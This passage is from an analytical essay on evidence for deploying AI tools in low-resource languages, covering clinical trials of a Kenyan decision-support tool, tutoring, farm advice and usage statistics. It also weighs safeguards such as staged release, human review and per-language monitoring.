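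*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers who had the tool with officers who did not. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) followed with a randomised trial.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
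| Comparison | Clinicians with and without the tool | Clinicians assigned at random to have the tool or not |
| Main outcome | Errors found by independent doctors | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Failure in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without |

The first result amounts to one diagnostic error avoided in about every 18 visits. The team, which included staff of both Penda and OpenAI, also had GPT-4.1 grade the visits. Its grades showed 22% fewer treatment errors, so relying on a model judge would have overstated the benefit that doctors found.

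In the trial, the raw treatment failure rate was slightly lower among patients whose clinicians did not have the tool. But some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. The largest clinic had 1,088 patients in the group treated with the tool and 401 in the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an effect between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

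The trial did find that experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes when the officer had the tool. Patients in that group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents per patient. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison, and they left out the cost of building and running the system.

Okumu (2026), in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, argued for caution because two studies of the tool had shown different results. The results differed mostly because the studies measured different things. Korom and colleagues had also telephoned patients, and found that 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others did not feel better, a gap that chance could explain. Both studies found better care, as documented, but no clear change in health. According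 to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Neither study shows how well GPT-4o serves patients in Swahili, because patients never saw the tool. An officer listened to them, asked questions and wrote up the visit before the model received any input. A chatbot that talks to patients directly would have to do all of that itself.

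### Schools, farms and small businesses

Evidence from schools is encouraging but doesn't show whether AI tutoring works in low-resource languages. The World Bank combined six randomised studies of AI tutoring from five countries and found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations, which it equates to about half a year of ordinary schooling. Gains were larger in Ghana (0.36 in mathematics) and Nigeria (0.31 overall), but English is an official language in both countries, and the World Bank does not report results by language. The other three countries were China, Türkiye and the United States, none of which has a low-resource main language. Small pilots may also overstate what a large programme would achieve.

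In Türkiye, students who practised with a standard ChatGPT-style interface did better while they had it, but once they lost access, they did worse than students who had never had it. A version designed to protect learning reduced this harm. A test of the model's answers would have missed the harm, because the answers were helpful.

In farming, the most impressive figures come from studies with weak designs. Farmers in seven African countries who used an advice service called Virtual Agronomist had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not. The World Bank warns that farmers who sign up may already be better managers or have more money for fertiliser. In Ethiopia, a programme that gave more than 50,000 smallholders advice for their own plots raised wheat yields by 38%. That figure is reported without details of a control group, and it reflects better fertiliser advice, so it provides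 little evidence about whether a model can hold a conversation in Amharic.

Projects that operate in farmers' own languages have mostly measured the quality of the answers. *KrishokBondhu* (Ameen, Islam and Aktar, 2025) describes a telephone line that answers questions in spoken Bengali. In a pilot, 72.7% of its answers were of high quality, but the pilot did not track what happened to the crops.

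*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five such services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The services convert a spoken question to text, translate it, generate an answer, translate the answer, and convert it to speech. Weak speech recognition and translation for low-resource languages lowered the quality of the whole chain. If each of the five steps preserved the meaning 95% of the time, independently of the others, the meaning would survive all five for only 77% of questions (0.95⁵).

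Even when researchers measure outcomes, an average result is not enough. In a trial with small business owners in Kenya, a business assistant built on GPT-4 improved the performance of firms that were already doing well and worsened that of firms without the practices needed to use its advice.

### What usage data measure

Usage data cover far more people than any trial. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and other economies. In 2025 the share was 9.9% in countries whose main language is low-resource and 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for income, internet access, electricity and age reduced this 11-point difference to 2.1 points, with a margin of error of 1.7.

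The researchers call this a shortfall of about 20%, because 2.1 points is 21% of the actual usage rate. The shortfall is 17% of the 12.1% usage rate they would expect without the language disadvantage.

They conclude that language is an independent barrier to adoption, which goes somewhat further than their results support. Two of the four statistical methods they tried gave ranges that just included zero. They also did not adjust for literacy or schooling, and low levels of either could reduce usage in the same countries. Finally, they assigned each country a single dominant language, so Ethiopia counts as a low-resource country, but Chad, Benin and the Democratic Republic of Congo count as high-resource ones, even though many people there speak little French. Such misclassification could hide part of a real effect.

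Income explains much of the remaining difference in use. In May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries, according to Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*. In the poorest countries, five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of an average person's budget. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, also found that income per head strongly predicts how fast adoption grows.

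The World Bank's August 2026 comparison of languages counts speakers and web addresses, so it shows how much text a language has online but doesn't measure usage or quality. In a separate survey for the World Development Report, more than three quarters of the 24 governments of poorer countries that responded named weak AI in local languages as an important barrier. The sample is small and the answers are officials' opinions, but they suggest that people trying to run public services see the problem.

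High usage in a country doesn't show that a model works in its languages. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) examined 686,722 conversations from 2024 with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot. In Africa and Asia, people used English far more than the number of English speakers would suggest, and African languages were almost absent. A student in Addis Ababa who asks for help in English counts as an Ethiopian user but provides no evidence of how well the model works in Amharic. People may have used English because the chatbot performed poorly in their local languages. They may also have used it for schoolwork, which was the most common use in most countries and which many pupils have to do in English. How much each reason contributed is unclear from the study, and models have improved since 2024.

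Usage also depends on things that have little to do with the quality of the answers. When Penda audited 100 visits with an early version of AI Consult, reviewers rated the advice good or outstanding in 85. Yet officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits, because they had to click a button to get advice. One of the Indian health organisations that Hamna and colleagues interviewed had built a chatbot that never caught on because health workers preferred to ask colleagues or search the web. People may also keep using a tool that misleads them if they have no way to check its answers.

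### The dispute over waiting

Supporters of early deployment point out that withholding a useful tool also harms people, although nobody records those harms as incidents. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. In Nigeria, one public farming adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers. For many people the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a neighbour's guess or nothing, so it makes little sense to hold the chatbot to the standard of a good doctor. The World Bank says that where there is a critical shortage of trained staff, AI may be the only realistic way to provide some services at scale.

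Those who wait for proof before deploying may also never get it. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a likely heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and Njeri said that without the tool, "That child would have just gone home." Even a trial of nearly 10,000 patients did not prove that the tool improves health outcomes, so if Penda had insisted on that proof first, Njeri would not have had the tool. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the question, argues that models can already do more than health care uses them for, and that the main obstacle is now putting them to use.

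Opponents reply that the people who bear the risk did not choose it. Patients in the Penda trial gave written consent, and independent reviewers examined every death and hospital admission. Someone who messages a hospital's new chatbot usually gets neither protection. A shortage of doctors increases the risk, since there may be no one to notice a wrong dose or treat its effects.

Errors in small languages are also less likely to be noticed. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000. With a million English conversations a month, that happens 1,000 times, and somebody will probably complain to a person who can read the answer. If a small language has only 500 conversations a month, it happens about once every two months, and the company may employ nobody who speaks the language. Users could often spot mistakes in older translation software from its broken sentences,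 but a current model can state a false fact in fluent prose. Daepp and Slaughter warn that as more people gain access, differences in safety between languages could determine who gets hurt.

An organisation cannot always deploy a system now and withdraw it later. The World Bank notes that commercial systems become more expensive to leave as they take in more of an organisation's data and become part of its daily work.

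Supporters' further argument, that use produces the data needed to improve a model, is weaker for the smallest languages. If people switch to English because the model is poor in their own language, early use produces hardly any text in that language, as the Copilot data suggest happened in Africa. Ordinary conversations also don't come with labels marking which answers were wrong. Data can be collected more safely, without patients having to take a chatbot's advice. In Malawi, a public partnership signed licensing agreements with media houses and government agencies, and expanded the available high-quality audio in Chichewa from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at an estimated cost of less than $10 an hour.

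The other arguments turn largely on quantities that someone could measure. Take a person who would otherwise get no advice. Let p be the share of answers that are right, and suppose a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good. The tool helps on balance if

p > (1 − p) × c, or c < p/(1 − p).

| Share of right answers | A wrong answer may do up to this many times as much harm as a right one does good |
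|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 85% | 5.7 |
| 95% | 19 |

Advice on when to sow might pass this test with p at 70%, while advice on a child's dose might fail it at 95%. If a nurse is available, a right answer adds less, so p must be higher to pass. The calculation doesn't account for who gets the benefit and who suffers the harm, which is the opponents' point about consent. But the supporters' case still depends on p. A developer who has never tested the model in Amharic doesn't know p, and so can't claim that Amharic speakers are better off with the model than with nothing. For low-stakes uses a rough estimate is enough, and a test of a few hundred questions can supply one, so the case for skipping that test is much weaker than the case for skipping a long trial.

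### Staged release and other safeguards

Penda's history is the best example of a middle course. It released an early version in February 2024, audited 100 visits, rebuilt the tool, and in 2025 gave the new version to about half its officers to compare the two groups. The benefits grew after the first weeks, once Penda had begun encouraging officers to use the tool. An organisation that can't train everybody at once can choose at random who goes first, and so run a trial at little extra cost. Enrolment can also be quick, as it was for Agweyu and colleagues, who enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks.

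The audit's reviewers found no unsafe advice in the 99 visits they could assess, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. In the later trial, experts judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two results don't contradict each other, because red alerts are not a random sample of the tool's advice and the tool had changed between the audit and the trial. An audit of 100 cases that finds no unsafe advice should still be followed by a larger one before a wide release.

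Penda staged its release by clinician. Developers could likewise release a model one language at a time, but evidence on how well that works is lacking. A clinic could easily offer its chatbot in Amharic first and in Oromo after a separate test. This would be harder for the maker of a general chatbot, because users can type in any language. The maker could still withhold functions such as dosage advice in untested languages. The main danger is that speakers of small languages would never get access, so a staged plan needs a pass mark and a date for each language.

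Simulated patients can help find problems before the first stage. *SIM-UT* (2026) proposes this for medical chatbots whose users write in isiZulu, Afrikaans, or Hindi typed in Latin letters and mixed with English. The simulation's usefulness depends on how well it imitates such writing, so speakers of the language have to check it.

Publishing a list of tested languages with their scores takes a developer little extra work once it has run the tests. No trial has shown that such lists protect users, but there is evidence that publicity changes companies' behaviour. After researchers publicly named companies whose commercial AI systems made more errors for some groups, those companies reduced the errors substantially within months, while competitors outside the audit did not. A list without scores, which is all California requires of the largest developers, would put less pressure on them.

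There is less evidence for warnings to users. A notice that answers in Amharic may be unreliable is honest, but it doesn't help a patient tell a good answer from a bad one, and it has to be in Amharic itself. Penda's experience suggests that people stop noticing warnings that appear too often. When its team set the threshold for red alerts too low, clinicians could begin to ignore them, so the team reserved red for serious problems. Users would probably come to ignore a banner under every answer too. A warning that appears only when someone asks about a dose or a dangerous symptom, and names a person to contact, seems more promising, though it also needs testing.

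Human review is the safeguard with the most evidence, and the evidence is mixed. In the Penda trial, officers fully followed 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts that the experts examined, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's choice justified in only 284 cases. They rated 918 of the alerts safe and appropriate and the other 82 neutral or bad, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified choices involved good advice. By the experts' standards, the officers' review seems to have prevented more benefit than harm. This doesn't justify removing the officers, since one piece of dangerous advice may matter more than several missed improvements. But it does mean that reviewers need training and time, and that an organisation can't assume a human in the loop will catch the model's mistakes.

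Reviewers are also scarce, and the case for early deployment is strongest where there are none. Tutoring partly avoids this problem, because one teacher can supervise a large group of pupils who each work with a model. A clinic could similarly let the chatbot answer routine questions without review and have a nurse approve every answer about medicines, pregnancy or small children.

Monitoring after release can catch problems that earlier tests missed, but only if reviewers examine each language separately. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. With roughly 20,000 visits in the group that had the tool, that would put the true rate below about one in 6,700 if staff had recognised and reported every such case, which is unlikely. Languages that few users speak also need deliberate sampling. If 1% of a service's conversations are in Oromo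 and its staff review 1,000 conversations at random each month, they will see about ten in Oromo. If nine of those are good, the margin of error on that 90% is about 19 percentage points. Reviewing 100 Oromo conversations would cut it to about 6 points and take one fluent nurse a few days a month.
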